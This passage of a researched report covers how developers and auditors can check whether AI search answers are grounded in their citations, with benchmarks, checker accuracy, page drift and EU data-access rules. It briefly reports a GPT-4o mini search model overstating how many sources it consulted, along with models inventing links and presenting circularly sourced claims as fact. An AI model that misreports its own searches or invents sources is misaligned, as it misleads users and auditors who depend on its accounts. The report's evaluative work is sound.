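Influence = 0.8 × change in the answer + 0.2 × change in the citations

The change in the answer is the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two versions. The change in the citations is calculated the same way, using cited documents instead of words. If the two answers contain ten distinct words between them and share six, the answer has changed by 0.4. If the original cites documents 1 and 2 and the new answer cites 1 and 3, they share one of three documents, so the citations have changed by 0.67. The influence score is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.45.

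Faizan and Alharthi report these scores for only one question: whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists. The removal test then sorted the ten retrieved documents as follows:

| | Influential | Less influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

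On this reading, a perfect set of citations omitted seven documents that affected the answer and included one that barely affected it. Faizan and Alharthi call this the citation-influence gap and suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

The scores don't justify that conclusion. They average 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65, including the two in the "less influential" column. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the words. The system also sets its threshold at or above the median score for each question, so the labels mostly rank documents against one another. A small model may rephrase its answer whenever the prompt changes. Swapping one irrelevant passage for another would test this, much as Khan and Bhuyan's control did for added phrases, but Faizan and Alharthi don't report such a control.

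They acknowledge that their measure is a substitute. They would have preferred to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all possible answers shift when a document is removed, but their software didn't give them access to those probabilities. They prove that if the model is confident in each word, a changed answer implies a real shift in the probabilities. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the probabilities stayed the same. If removing a document cuts the probability of a word from 90% to 60%, the model still picks that word and the score doesn't change.

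The number of runs needed to test influence is another obstacle. A question with ten documents needs eleven runs, one with all the documents and one with each document removed. All 7,405 questions would need 81,455 runs, so Faizan and Alharthi switched the influence test off for the full evaluation. ProvenAI offers a useful way to separate the three layers, but it doesn't show how often the cited documents differ from the ones that influenced the answer.

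### Five pages, one origin

An answer can cite five pages that support its claim and still rest on a single guess, if four of the pages copied the fifth. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect this. In one scenario, several pages say the fictional town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

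The benchmark has 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas. All concern invented people, places and things, so models can't answer from training. In 96 matched controls, at least two independent primary records support the same claim. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models the pages and counted how often each presented the claim as established fact. A good model should do this rarely for the weak claims and usually for the controls.

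| Model | Weak claims presented as fact | Well-supported claims presented as fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

The other three models, GPT-4.1 mini and two open Qwen models, scored between 53% and 74% on the weak claims. When a page had an editor's note that the figure was unverified, no model presented the figure as fact in more than 4% of cases. The models could respond to an explicit warning, but many didn't detect the problem from the citations.

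A low score doesn't prove that a model followed the citations, because the original page often sounds unreliable and the model may have reacted to that instead. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in the same neutral style. The scenarios in each pair differed only in two citation links, which led the pages back to either one shared origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as fact in 4 cases with a shared origin and 93 with independent origins. For o3 the numbers were 12 and 71, and for Opus 0 and 50. Claude Sonnet, which had a perfect score on the weak claims, rose only from 53 to 62, and Haiku from 68 to 75, so those two had mostly been reacting to the wording of the original page.

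### What a summary loses

Research systems often have one model read the sources and another write the answer. Jiao and colleagues tested what information this handoff preserves. When asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 of them as fact. Attaching its assessment of the sources to the summary reduced that number to 3.

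The models that wrote the answers relied heavily on the verdict. When Claude Opus supplied correct verdicts, four OpenAI models presented none of the weak claims as fact and accepted every control. Jiao and colleagues then replaced Claude Opus with a less capable model, which wrongly judged 41 weak claims to have independent sources. The four OpenAI models each received those 41 wrong verdicts and presented the claim as fact in 159 of the 164 cases. An auditor who sees only the final answer couldn't tell whether the writing model ignored a warning or received a wrong verdict.

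The scenarios are artificial, with five short pages and one claim each, so the percentages don't show how often search products make this mistake on the live web. The scenarios also make copying easier to trace than it usually is, because every page names its source. Real pages often copy without a link, so an investigator has to compare publication dates and look for similar wording, which requires the text of the pages as the model received them.

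## How can a developer check grounding, and where does the check fail?

A developer can check an answer against its cited pages without the provider's help. But under agent-mediated access, the developer usually has to download those pages after the model has answered, so they may differ from what the model read. Failed downloads and errors by the checking software can also distort the result.

### From answer to verdict

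The table lists the seven steps of the check. The middle column applies if the developer passed the API's results to a model and saved them.

| Step | With a raw data API | With agent-mediated access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer into claims | The developer does this | The developer does this |
| 2. Map each claim to its citation | The program can number the passages and tell the model to cite the numbers | The program has to interpret the provider's links and text positions |
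| 3. Fetch the page | The program already holds the text it gave the model | The program downloads the page again |
| 4. Take a snapshot | The saved text is the snapshot | The program saves a later copy, which may differ |
| 5. Find the relevant passage | The program searches the passages it sent | The program searches the whole page |
| 6. Judge support | The checker reads what the model read | The checker may read text the model never received |
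| 7. Log the result | Queries, rankings and text are already in the developer's system | The program saves the fields the provider returns and marks the rest as missing |

The way a program splits an answer into claims affects what the check can find. In the Claude Shannon example, one sentence gives both a birth date and a birthplace, but the excerpt from the cited page covers only the date. Splitting the sentence into two claims separates the confirmed date from the unconfirmed birthplace. The splitting software can also drop a claim. *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers claim by claim, tested its checker against two people with legal training. They labelled claims that the software had already split, so the test couldn't reveal any it had dropped. To find dropped claims, a person has to split a sample of answers independently.

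There is no standard rule for mapping claims to citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Amani and colleagues looked first at the citation directly after each claim. If a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, it has three cited claims under the first rule, but one cited claim and two uncited ones if the link covers only the last sentence. A developer should choose a rule before checking and count uncited claims separately.

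Fetching a page can fail without an error message. A web server sends a status code with each response, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, found that 20.9% of the pages a simple downloader received with this code lacked the main content. Some were bot checks or error pages, and others were empty frames that a browser fills in by running scripts. Zhang caught 86% of the unusable responses with three cheap tests, which wrongly flagged about 6% of good pages:

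- The response has fewer than 930 characters of text.
- The site redirected the request to its homepage.
- The text resembles what the site returns for a made-up address.

Opening a page in a full browser took a median of 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple download, so it makes sense to use the browser only for flagged pages.

The snapshot should include the page's text, its final address and the time of the download, as far as the contract allows storage. It should also include a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if the text does.

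The checker then needs the right part of the page. For their relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, which could remove the decisive passage from a long report. Zhang instead gave the checker the 4,000-character stretch that best matched the claim.

Judging whether a source supports a claim takes more than a yes or no. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, uses five labels for citations: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. Its instructions to the checker include "Failed acquisition is not contradiction". Onweller and colleagues gave a zero to claims that the cited page contradicted, claims it didn't mention and uncertain cases, so their scores don't distinguish errors from a lack of evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier agreed with human labels on only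 46% of a sample, partly because it confused works that don't exist with works it couldn't reach.

The log should contain the provider's original response, the model and tool versions, the settings, the outcome of each download, and the checker's verdict and version. Developers who use OpenAI's search should include `web_search_call.action.sources` in each request so that the log also contains the consulted sources.

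### How quickly do cited pages change or vanish?

Most cited pages seem to stay the same for at least a few days. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) hashed the text of pages that Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT cited in answers about bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear, and compared the hashes every day for nine days in February 2026. The text on the most frequently cited sites rarely changed from one day to the next. A few sites, such as runnersworld.com, had a different hash every day, probably because of advertisements or timestamps. An identical hash rules out a change in the text, but if the hashes differ, someone should compare the two versions to see whether the change matters.

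After three years, much more is missing. Zhang took 6,156 pairs of claims and cited pages from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers that experts had checked, with evidence passages from 2023. In October 2026 Zhang tried to download the pages again:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Page gone | 11.0% |
| Download blocked or failed for another reason | 36.4% |
| Status 200, but no usable content | 12.2% |
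| Usable page | 40.5% |

A person with an ordinary browser could probably open many of the blocked pages, but an automated check is likely to run into the same blocks.

Of the usable pages whose 2023 text had supported the claim, 5.8% no longer supported it. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had treated every response with status 200 as the real page. In that count, 217 of the 274 apparent changes were unusable responses such as bot checks and error pages, so a developer who relies on status codes could easily blame a model for download errors. Zhang's automatic labeling also rejected some good pages, which could have hidden real changes, so 5.8% may be too low.

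Neither study covers the period between nine days and three years, when many complaints about an answer would arrive. For a longer period, *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023.

A dead link may point to a page that has been removed or to one that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links didn't work. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, and classified a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none. By this test, 3–13%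 of each system's links were invented.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the test can also overstate them, because it counts a real page as invented if the Wayback Machine never saved it. This problem may be growing as publishers block the archive for fear that AI companies will train models on archived articles. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including the New York Times, deny access to the archive's crawler. heise online's *Fighting AI training* describes a Nieman Journalism Lab analysis that found restrictions at more than 340 local news sites. As a result, the Wayback Machine is becoming a less reliable substitute for the developer's own snapshot, especially for news.

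Even a snapshot of a page taken when the model answers can differ from what the model read, because the search tool may have used an older copy. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a 15-day experiment in which researchers published test pages and deleted them after day 11. Some AI search products kept citing the deleted pages. A developer who found such a page missing might wrongly assume that it was deleted after the answer.

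### How accurate are automated checkers?

The accuracy of a language model as a checker depends on the claims and on how strictly the model defines support.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems. Both rated support as full, partial or none. When the human judges couldn't see GPT-4o's label, they agreed with it in 56% of 6,742 cases. They found no support in 35% of the cases, while GPT-4o found none in 18%, so the choice of judge alone could nearly double the measured error rate.

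The human labels weren't clearly better than GPT-4o's. Another person reviewed 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, although agreement was low with both. When the judges saw GPT-4o's label first, their agreement with it rose to 72%, but some of them may have deferred to it.

Newer models can do better on some tasks. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models each agreed with one human annotator on 90–95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three models, had judged about half of these claims supported and the rest unsupported. A developer's own claims will rarely be so evenly split, and overall agreement doesn't show whether a checker tends to be too strict or too lenient.

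In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models accept unsupported claims and how often they reject supported ones. They generated a report on 25 subjects, inserted errors into about 60% of its claims and had eight models check the resulting 624 pairs of claims and sources. One altered claim defined a Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the most obvious ones. But they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that did support the claim, and more expensive models were not reliably more accurate.

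The report was deliberately difficult, and its sources supported only 18.4% of the pairs, so the models might reject fewer good citations in ordinary answers. Leung and colleagues also counted a link as working if it returned status 200, but Zhang's results suggest that some of those responses could have lacked the page's content.

This strictness matters for the results from Onweller and colleagues, who tested 14 models with the method that Leung and colleagues adopted. For the leading closed models, at least 94% of links worked, but the sources supported only 39–77% of the claims. If the checker rejected many good citations, the true rates of support were higher. In a separate test, the share of supported claims fell as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, from 79% to 17% in GPT-5.4's reports and from 80% to 58% in Claude Opus 4.6's. The checker's strictness is less likely to explain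 that decline, unless longer searches also produced claims that were harder to judge.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 200 claims, each citing a different page. Twenty of the pages have changed since the answer was written or can't be reached, which leaves 180 claims to check. An automated checker flags 36 of these (20%) as unsupported.

To correct this figure, the developer needs two measurements from a sample that people have labelled:

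- Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that the checker flags, here 90%.
- Specificity is the share of supported claims that it correctly passes, here 95%. It therefore wrongly flags the other 5%.

If the true unsupported rate is *u*, the checker will flag 0.90*u* of the claims correctly and 0.05(1 − *u*) by mistake. The total is 0.05 + 0.85*u*, and the developer observed 0.20. Solving for *u* gives:

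*u* = (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.176, or 17.6%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. By this estimate, about 32 of the 180 claims are unsupported. The checker probably caught 29 of them, missed 3 and wrongly flagged 7 supported claims. The correction can't identify those 7, so a person still has to review the flagged claims before the developer acts on any of them.

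The 17.6% rate covers only the 180 claims the developer could check. If all 20 missing pages supported their claims, the rate over all 200 would be 31.8 / 200, or 15.9%. If none did, it would be 51.8 / 200, or 25.9%. This range requires no assumption about the missing pages. Applying the 17.6% to all 200 claims would require assuming that the missing pages were like the others, which is doubtful if most of them are forums or news sites that block downloads.

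Sampling error adds uncertainty. With 180 claims, the usual 95% confidence interval around 17.6% runs from about 11% to 25%, even if the developer knows the checker's error rates exactly. Including the missing pages widens the range to roughly 10–32% of all 200 claims. Claims from the same answer often share a cause of error, which would widen the range further.

The result is even more sensitive to specificity. With sensitivity still at 90%, the same 36 flags give very different answers:

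| Specificity | Corrected unsupported rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 12.5% |
| 82% | 2.8% |
| 53% | Below zero, so impossible |

The last two rows use the highest and lowest specificity that Leung and colleagues found. A checker with 53% specificity would wrongly flag 47% of supported claims, so it could hardly have flagged only 20% of the total. A developer who gets an impossible result like this can conclude that the error rates don't fit the data.

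The developer shouldn't borrow error rates from a published benchmark. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that the labelled sample must be drawn from the same population as the claims and selected in the same way, or the correction will be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The correction also depends on the human labels, which Thakur and colleagues found to be unreliable in places.

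*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns, so few or no flags would be weak evidence that the true error rate is low.

### Finding the cause of an unsupported claim

Suppose an answer states that a museum opens on Mondays in January, but the cited page now lists Monday as a closing day in winter. The check correctly marks the claim as unsupported. At least four different failures could have produced this result:

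| Cause | What happened | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | The search supplied only an old snippet with last year's hours | Queries, ranked results and text retrieved |
| Filtering | The search found the winter hours, but a filter removed them | Text retrieved and text passed to the model |
| Misreading | The winter hours reached the model, but it gave the wrong answer | Text passed to the model, and the answer |
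| Later change | The page listed Monday opening at the time, and the museum changed its hours afterwards | A snapshot from the time of the answer |

A developer who used a raw data API and saved the text can compare these records in order. If the winter hours are missing from the retrieved text, either the search missed them or the copy of the page was outdated. If they appear in the retrieved text but not in the prompt, the developer's own filter removed them. If they appear in the prompt, the model misread them.

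With agent-mediated access, a snapshot of the page taken promptly can reveal a later change, but it can't distinguish among the other three causes. The provider's partial records sometimes help. OpenAI's list of consulted sources can show whether the search found the museum's site. Anthropic's result includes the page's age, which might suggest an outdated copy. A developer who turns off dynamic filtering can also rule out that filter as a cause in future answers. None of this shows whether the sentence about winter hours reached the model.

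Each cause needs a different fix. Better search settings may help with poor retrieval, while misreading may require another model or clearer instructions. If the museum changed its hours later, the model made no mistake. A developer who can't identify the cause has to try the fixes one at a time and measure whether the error rate falls.

Asking the same question again won't reliably recover the original evidence. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* compared the websites cited in repeated runs of the same query over nine days. It measured overlap as the number of sites two answers shared, divided by the total number of distinct sites cited across the two. If each answer cites four sites and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33–0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity, although most of the cited pages it monitored had not changed.

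The differences grow over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how consistently AI search engines favoured some pages of a website over others. Within a two-week period, 63–67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Between periods ten weeks apart, only 14% was shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. If a developer investigates an answer from March by repeating the question in June, the result will mostly reflect how the system behaves in June.

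### Citations lost in the developer's own software

A claim can also appear unsupported because of a fault in the software between the provider and the check. Developers have documented three kinds of failure in which the model searched the web but the citations didn't reach the application intact.

The first problem affected TLMResponses, a tool that scores model responses. OpenAI changed its format for web search results and added a field for sources, after which the tool could no longer read or score the web addresses. Tonyhrule (2025) wrote a fix, but when a reviewer tried it, the addresses were still missing because the reviewer had forgotten to request the sources field. Another reviewer asked for a clear error message, since this mistake would "probably happen often". The fix was added to the software on 10 November 2025, but I can't tell from the discussion whether it included the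 message.

The second failure affected Fantasy, a programming library that supports several AI providers. Applications can receive an answer all at once or stream it in pieces as the model writes it. According to Carberry, who fixed the bug, Fantasy "silently dropped" citations from OpenAI's Responses API during streaming, but kept them when the answer arrived all at once. A developer who tested only complete answers would have missed the problem. The library already had a test for streamed web searches, but its simulated stream contained no separate citation messages. Carberry added them to the test along with the fix.

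The third failure involves structured output, which makes the model reply in a fixed format so a program can read each field. In *Web search on Responses API breaks inline citations*, a developer asked OpenAI's o3 model which company first created reusable rockets, requiring a reply with fields for a company name and a summary. The summary contained an internal citation marker where the link should have been, and the list of citations was empty. When the developer removed the required format, the citations reappeared.

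Developers have reported the same conflict on OpenAI's forum since the search tool was new, starting with the thread *Web search tool annotations for structured outputs*. In a thread about switching from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini, a developer changed only the model's name, and working links turned into internal markers. In *Web Search API*, one developer received citations in about one run out of ten. Another, who had the same trouble with Gemini, added a field for sources to the required format, but the model sometimes invented them, so this workaround can produce a record that looks complete but contains false links.

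None of these threads shows a fix. One reply from 28 December 2025 says the issue "still exists", but it describes answers that are cut off, which is a different fault. *Structured Output Breaks Annotation*, a report about GPT-4.1, ends with a request for the developer's code. The reports concern older models and don't show how often the problem occurs with current ones.

Developers can test for all three failures by sending a few fixed questions through every mode their application uses, including streaming and structured output, and repeating the test whenever they change the model or a library. If structured output removes the citations, they can request an ordinary answer, save its citations, and then convert the text. The conversion may alter a claim, so the check should use the original answer. The application can also raise an alert whenever a response records a search but contains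 no citations. Some alerts will be false, because a search may find nothing worth citing.

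## What happens to independent evaluation?

Outside researchers can still measure what AI search products answer and which pages they cite, often across thousands of questions. But under agent-mediated access, they usually can't tell whether a change in quality comes from the search, the filtering or the language model. Benchmarks with a fixed collection of documents can separate these parts, but they don't test the live services. In the European Union, researchers will be able to request internal data about ChatGPT from January 2027, although the law doesn't clearly cover the search tools that OpenAI and others sell to developers.

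### What ranked results let auditors measure

A ranked list is easy to study because it has the same form every time. An auditor can send the same queries to two search engines, or to one engine on two dates, and compare which sites rank highest, how varied the sources are and how much the list changes. This requires nothing from the companies except the results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example, Jiang's 2014 study of search concentration, bias and parochialism, which compared results collected in China from Google and the Chinese engines Baidu and Jike.

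Auditors often compare two lists using Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct pages across the two lists that appear on both. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top, so it falls when the same pages appear in a different order.

### Two audits of AI search

Kirsten and colleagues applied this approach to AI search in 2025. They sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI systems: Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the ordinary results), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar, and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searches and one that decides whether to search. The queries included some from real Bing and ChatGPT users, and questions about politics, science and shopping.

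The systems differed widely in how much they relied on the web. AI Overviews linked to a median of nine pages per query, compared with none for the version of GPT-4o that decides whether to search. That version answered 249 questions about capital cities correctly without searching, but it also reported the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when people were searching for the cause of his death. The researchers needed Google's top 100 results for each query to find that, on average, 27% of the websites behind an AI Overview were not among them.

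The researchers ran most of the queries twice, about two months apart. Link overlap between the two runs was 45% for Google's ordinary results and 18% for AI Overviews. The range of topics in the answers changed very little.

They also asked the AI systems 209 yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed, with the randomness setting at zero where the system allowed it. Google's AI Overview answered no, then yes, when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions, because Kirsten and colleagues kept only questions on which another model was almost evenly split.

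For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran a larger audit in December 2025. They sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the sources for the 7,439 queries where all three returned some. They also repeated 100 queries at the same moment to see how much the results vary by chance.

| Lists compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
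|---|---|
| Ordinary search, two simultaneous runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, two simultaneous runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two simultaneous runs | 0.46 |
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Chance can't explain the low similarity between the systems, since repeated runs of each system are far more similar to one another than to runs of the other systems. It probably can't explain the turnover in AI Overviews over two months either. Two simultaneous runs had a similarity of 0.66, while the two runs by Kirsten and colleagues, two months apart, had a similarity of 0.18. This comparison is rough because the audits used different queries. Kirsten and colleagues also found Gemini to be among the most consistent systems, while Grossman and colleagues found it to be the least consistent. One possible reason is that the first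 audit set Gemini's randomness to zero and the second kept the default.

Two conventional search engines can differ as much as ordinary and AI search do, so low overlap doesn't show that AI search chooses worse sources. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries and got an RBO of 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews.

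Gemini never cited any of 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, although ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned every one of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their content out of Gemini's training and its grounded answers. The auditors needed the ordinary search results to rule out the possibility that Google's index had nothing relevant from these sites.

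AI Overviews also cited sites that use the blocking setting less often than ordinary search did, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues could see the pages an AI Overview listed, but not the pages Google retrieved and left out, so they couldn't tell whether the difference arose when Google retrieved pages or when it wrote the overview.

Both audits obtained Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews through SerpApi, the company Google has sued over its scraping. SerpApi's copies seem accurate. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 ordinary searches by hand in a signed-in browser, the results had an RBO of 0.79 with SerpApi's, compared with 0.81 between two SerpApi runs. But anyone repeating these audits depends on a supplier that Google is trying to block, and on contracts that may restrict the analysis of grounded answers.

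### A small test of OpenAI's search tool

Outsiders can also change a product's settings and record what happens. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small documentation project, did this with OpenAI's search tool in March 2026 and published the results in *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*. The project wrote ten tests and did five runs with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5. The GPT-5 run covered only the two tests of domain filters, which restrict a search to certain websites or exclude them.

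GPT-4o searched every time it was asked about live data, recent events or open-ended research, and never for fixed facts or simple arithmetic. The list of consulted sources had 12 entries at both the low and high search-context settings. The high setting was slower in two of the three timed runs and faster in the third.

The domain filter that allows only chosen sites worked in one of six attempts, returning two pages from apnews.com, and the filter that excludes sites never worked. OpenAI's interface rejected each failed request as containing an unknown or unsupported parameter. The tester had tried several parameter names and two versions of the tool, so the fault may lie in a mismatch between the documentation, the software library and the model rather than in the filter itself. A rejected request is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice when LiteLLM ignores a site filter and searches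 anyway.

The recorded queries also showed that GPT-4o added old dates to its searches. For example, it searched for "latest developments in EU AI regulation 2023" more than two years after that date. An auditor who saw only the outdated answer might have blamed Bing, Google or another search provider.

*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* describes a second set of tests, in which the project asked a search version of GPT-4o mini to describe its own searches. The model reported 10 sources in one answer and "12 distinct sources" in another, but each answer had only one citation. The project concludes that the model often overstates its sources. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it compares sources the model reported consulting with sources it cited. The older interface used in these tests doesn't list consulted sources, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model consulted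 12 sources and cited one, or made the number up. A model's description of its own search is therefore poor evidence for an audit.

A handful of runs by one tester, on models that OpenAI has since superseded, prove almost nothing about current models. The finding that the source count stays constant is better supported for that older generation, since Kirsten and colleagues also varied GPT-4o's context setting and found that it did not materially affect the number of links or the content of the answers. Neither test included GPT-6.2 Astra. But the method is cheap enough to repeat with every new version, and a developer who relies on a domain filter should do so.

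### Did the model improve, or the search?

Suppose an auditor puts the same 1,000 questions to a search product in January and in July. It answers 70% correctly in January and 76% in July. Between the two tests, the provider switched to a new model, but the web, the index and the ranking also changed. Because these all changed together, the auditor can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

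A replay experiment separates them by giving each model both sets of search results. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old search results | 70 | 74 |
| New search results | 71 | 76 |

An outsider without logs sees only the scores of 70 and 76. The two hidden scores show that the new model adds 4 points with the old results and 5 with the new ones, while the new results add 1 point for the old model and 2 for the new one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the model. The new model may also make slightly better use of the new results, since the separate gains of 4 and 1 add up to one point less than the total gain of 6. But with 1,000 questions, one point is well within sampling error.

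The outsider would see the same scores of 70 and 76 if the hidden scores were 68 for the new model on old results and 78 for the old model on new results. The new model would then be 2 points worse on either set of results, and better search would have added 8 points. A developer who runs a separate search engine and adopts the new model because of the 6-point gain would get a worse product.

To measure the 74, an evaluator needs the January results as the old model received them. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the pages may have changed and the provider may have filtered them. To measure the 71, an evaluator needs access to the old model in July. If the provider still offers it with the current search tool, and the tool treats both models alike, an outsider can approximate this score without any logs. Once the provider retires the old model, no one can measure the 71, even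 with a complete log.

Replay is harder when the model writes its own queries. The new model may search for something the old one didn't, and the January log will have no results for that query. Walters and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every model the same frozen list of Brave results. To let models search freely, researchers have to freeze a whole collection of documents.

### Benchmarks with a fixed collection

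*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find facts that Anthropic used to test its filtering. It has 830 questions and 100,195 saved web documents. The researchers first had OpenAI's o3 search for pages that supported the known answers. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. To make the search difficult, the researchers used SerpApi to find misleading documents. Each question has an average of 76 of these and about six documents that contain evidence.

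Because the collection doesn't change, other researchers can repeat a test years later, or change one component and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues produced a real version of the replay table by pairing several models with different search methods. These included BM25, an older method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a language model to match meanings.

| | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
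|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing BM25 with the better search raises accuracy by about 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raises it by 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the better search. Someone who had only the lowest and highest scores would know that accuracy rose by about 56 points, but not that changing the model made more difference than changing the search.

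Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the documents labelled as evidence, and its accuracy rose to 93.5%. Most of its earlier errors therefore came from failing to find the evidence rather than misreading it.

By November 2026, the best results were close to the benchmark's limit. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's searches and controls what text the model receives. In agent-mediated access, the provider does this. All three harnesses searched the same index of passages. CORE, the researchers' own harness, uses a second model to rerank the passages and select a short snippet from each. GPT-5.4 can then request more of the surrounding text.

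| Collection | Questions | Documents | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,000 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6 million | 30.2% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a large web archive | 57 | 553 million | 50.9% | 56.1% | 68.4% |

Changing only the harness moved the score by 10 points on the original benchmark and 21 on Wikipedia. A product could therefore get much better or worse while its model and index stayed the same. The results for the largest collection are less certain than they look as percentages, because CORE's lead over OpenResearcher comes from seven more correct answers on 57 questions.

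A possible complication is that a newer model might have learned some answers in training, since the original BrowseComp questions date from 2025. In a control without search, the smaller Tongyi model answered only 4.6% correctly, but Vuong and colleagues report no such control for GPT-5.4.

These benchmarks test models with the researchers' search tools, so they can't show how up to date Bing's index is, which pages Google ranks first or what Anthropic's filters remove. A high score on BrowseComp-Plus shows that a model can do research with a good search tool, but not whether a product built on that model has one. The benchmarks also leave out part of the difficulty of the live web. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions for which they couldn't download every supporting page, so their benchmark favours pages that are easy to collect. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed collection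 misses changes to the web and that short reference answers are of little use for judging the quality of a long report.

### Researchers' rights to data in the EU

To explain a live service, researchers need the provider's internal records. The strongest legal claim to them comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data:

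| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal company data | Data publicly accessible on the service's interface |
| Who can apply | Vetted researchers | Researchers without vetting, including those at nonprofits |
| Useful for an audit of AI search | Possibly queries, results and retrieved text | Answers and visible citations |

Under Article 40(4), the research must help identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what the company does about them. These risks include harm to elections, public health and media pluralism. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains that researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which examines the request and sends it to the company. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that these rules don't cover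 the public data in Article 40(12).

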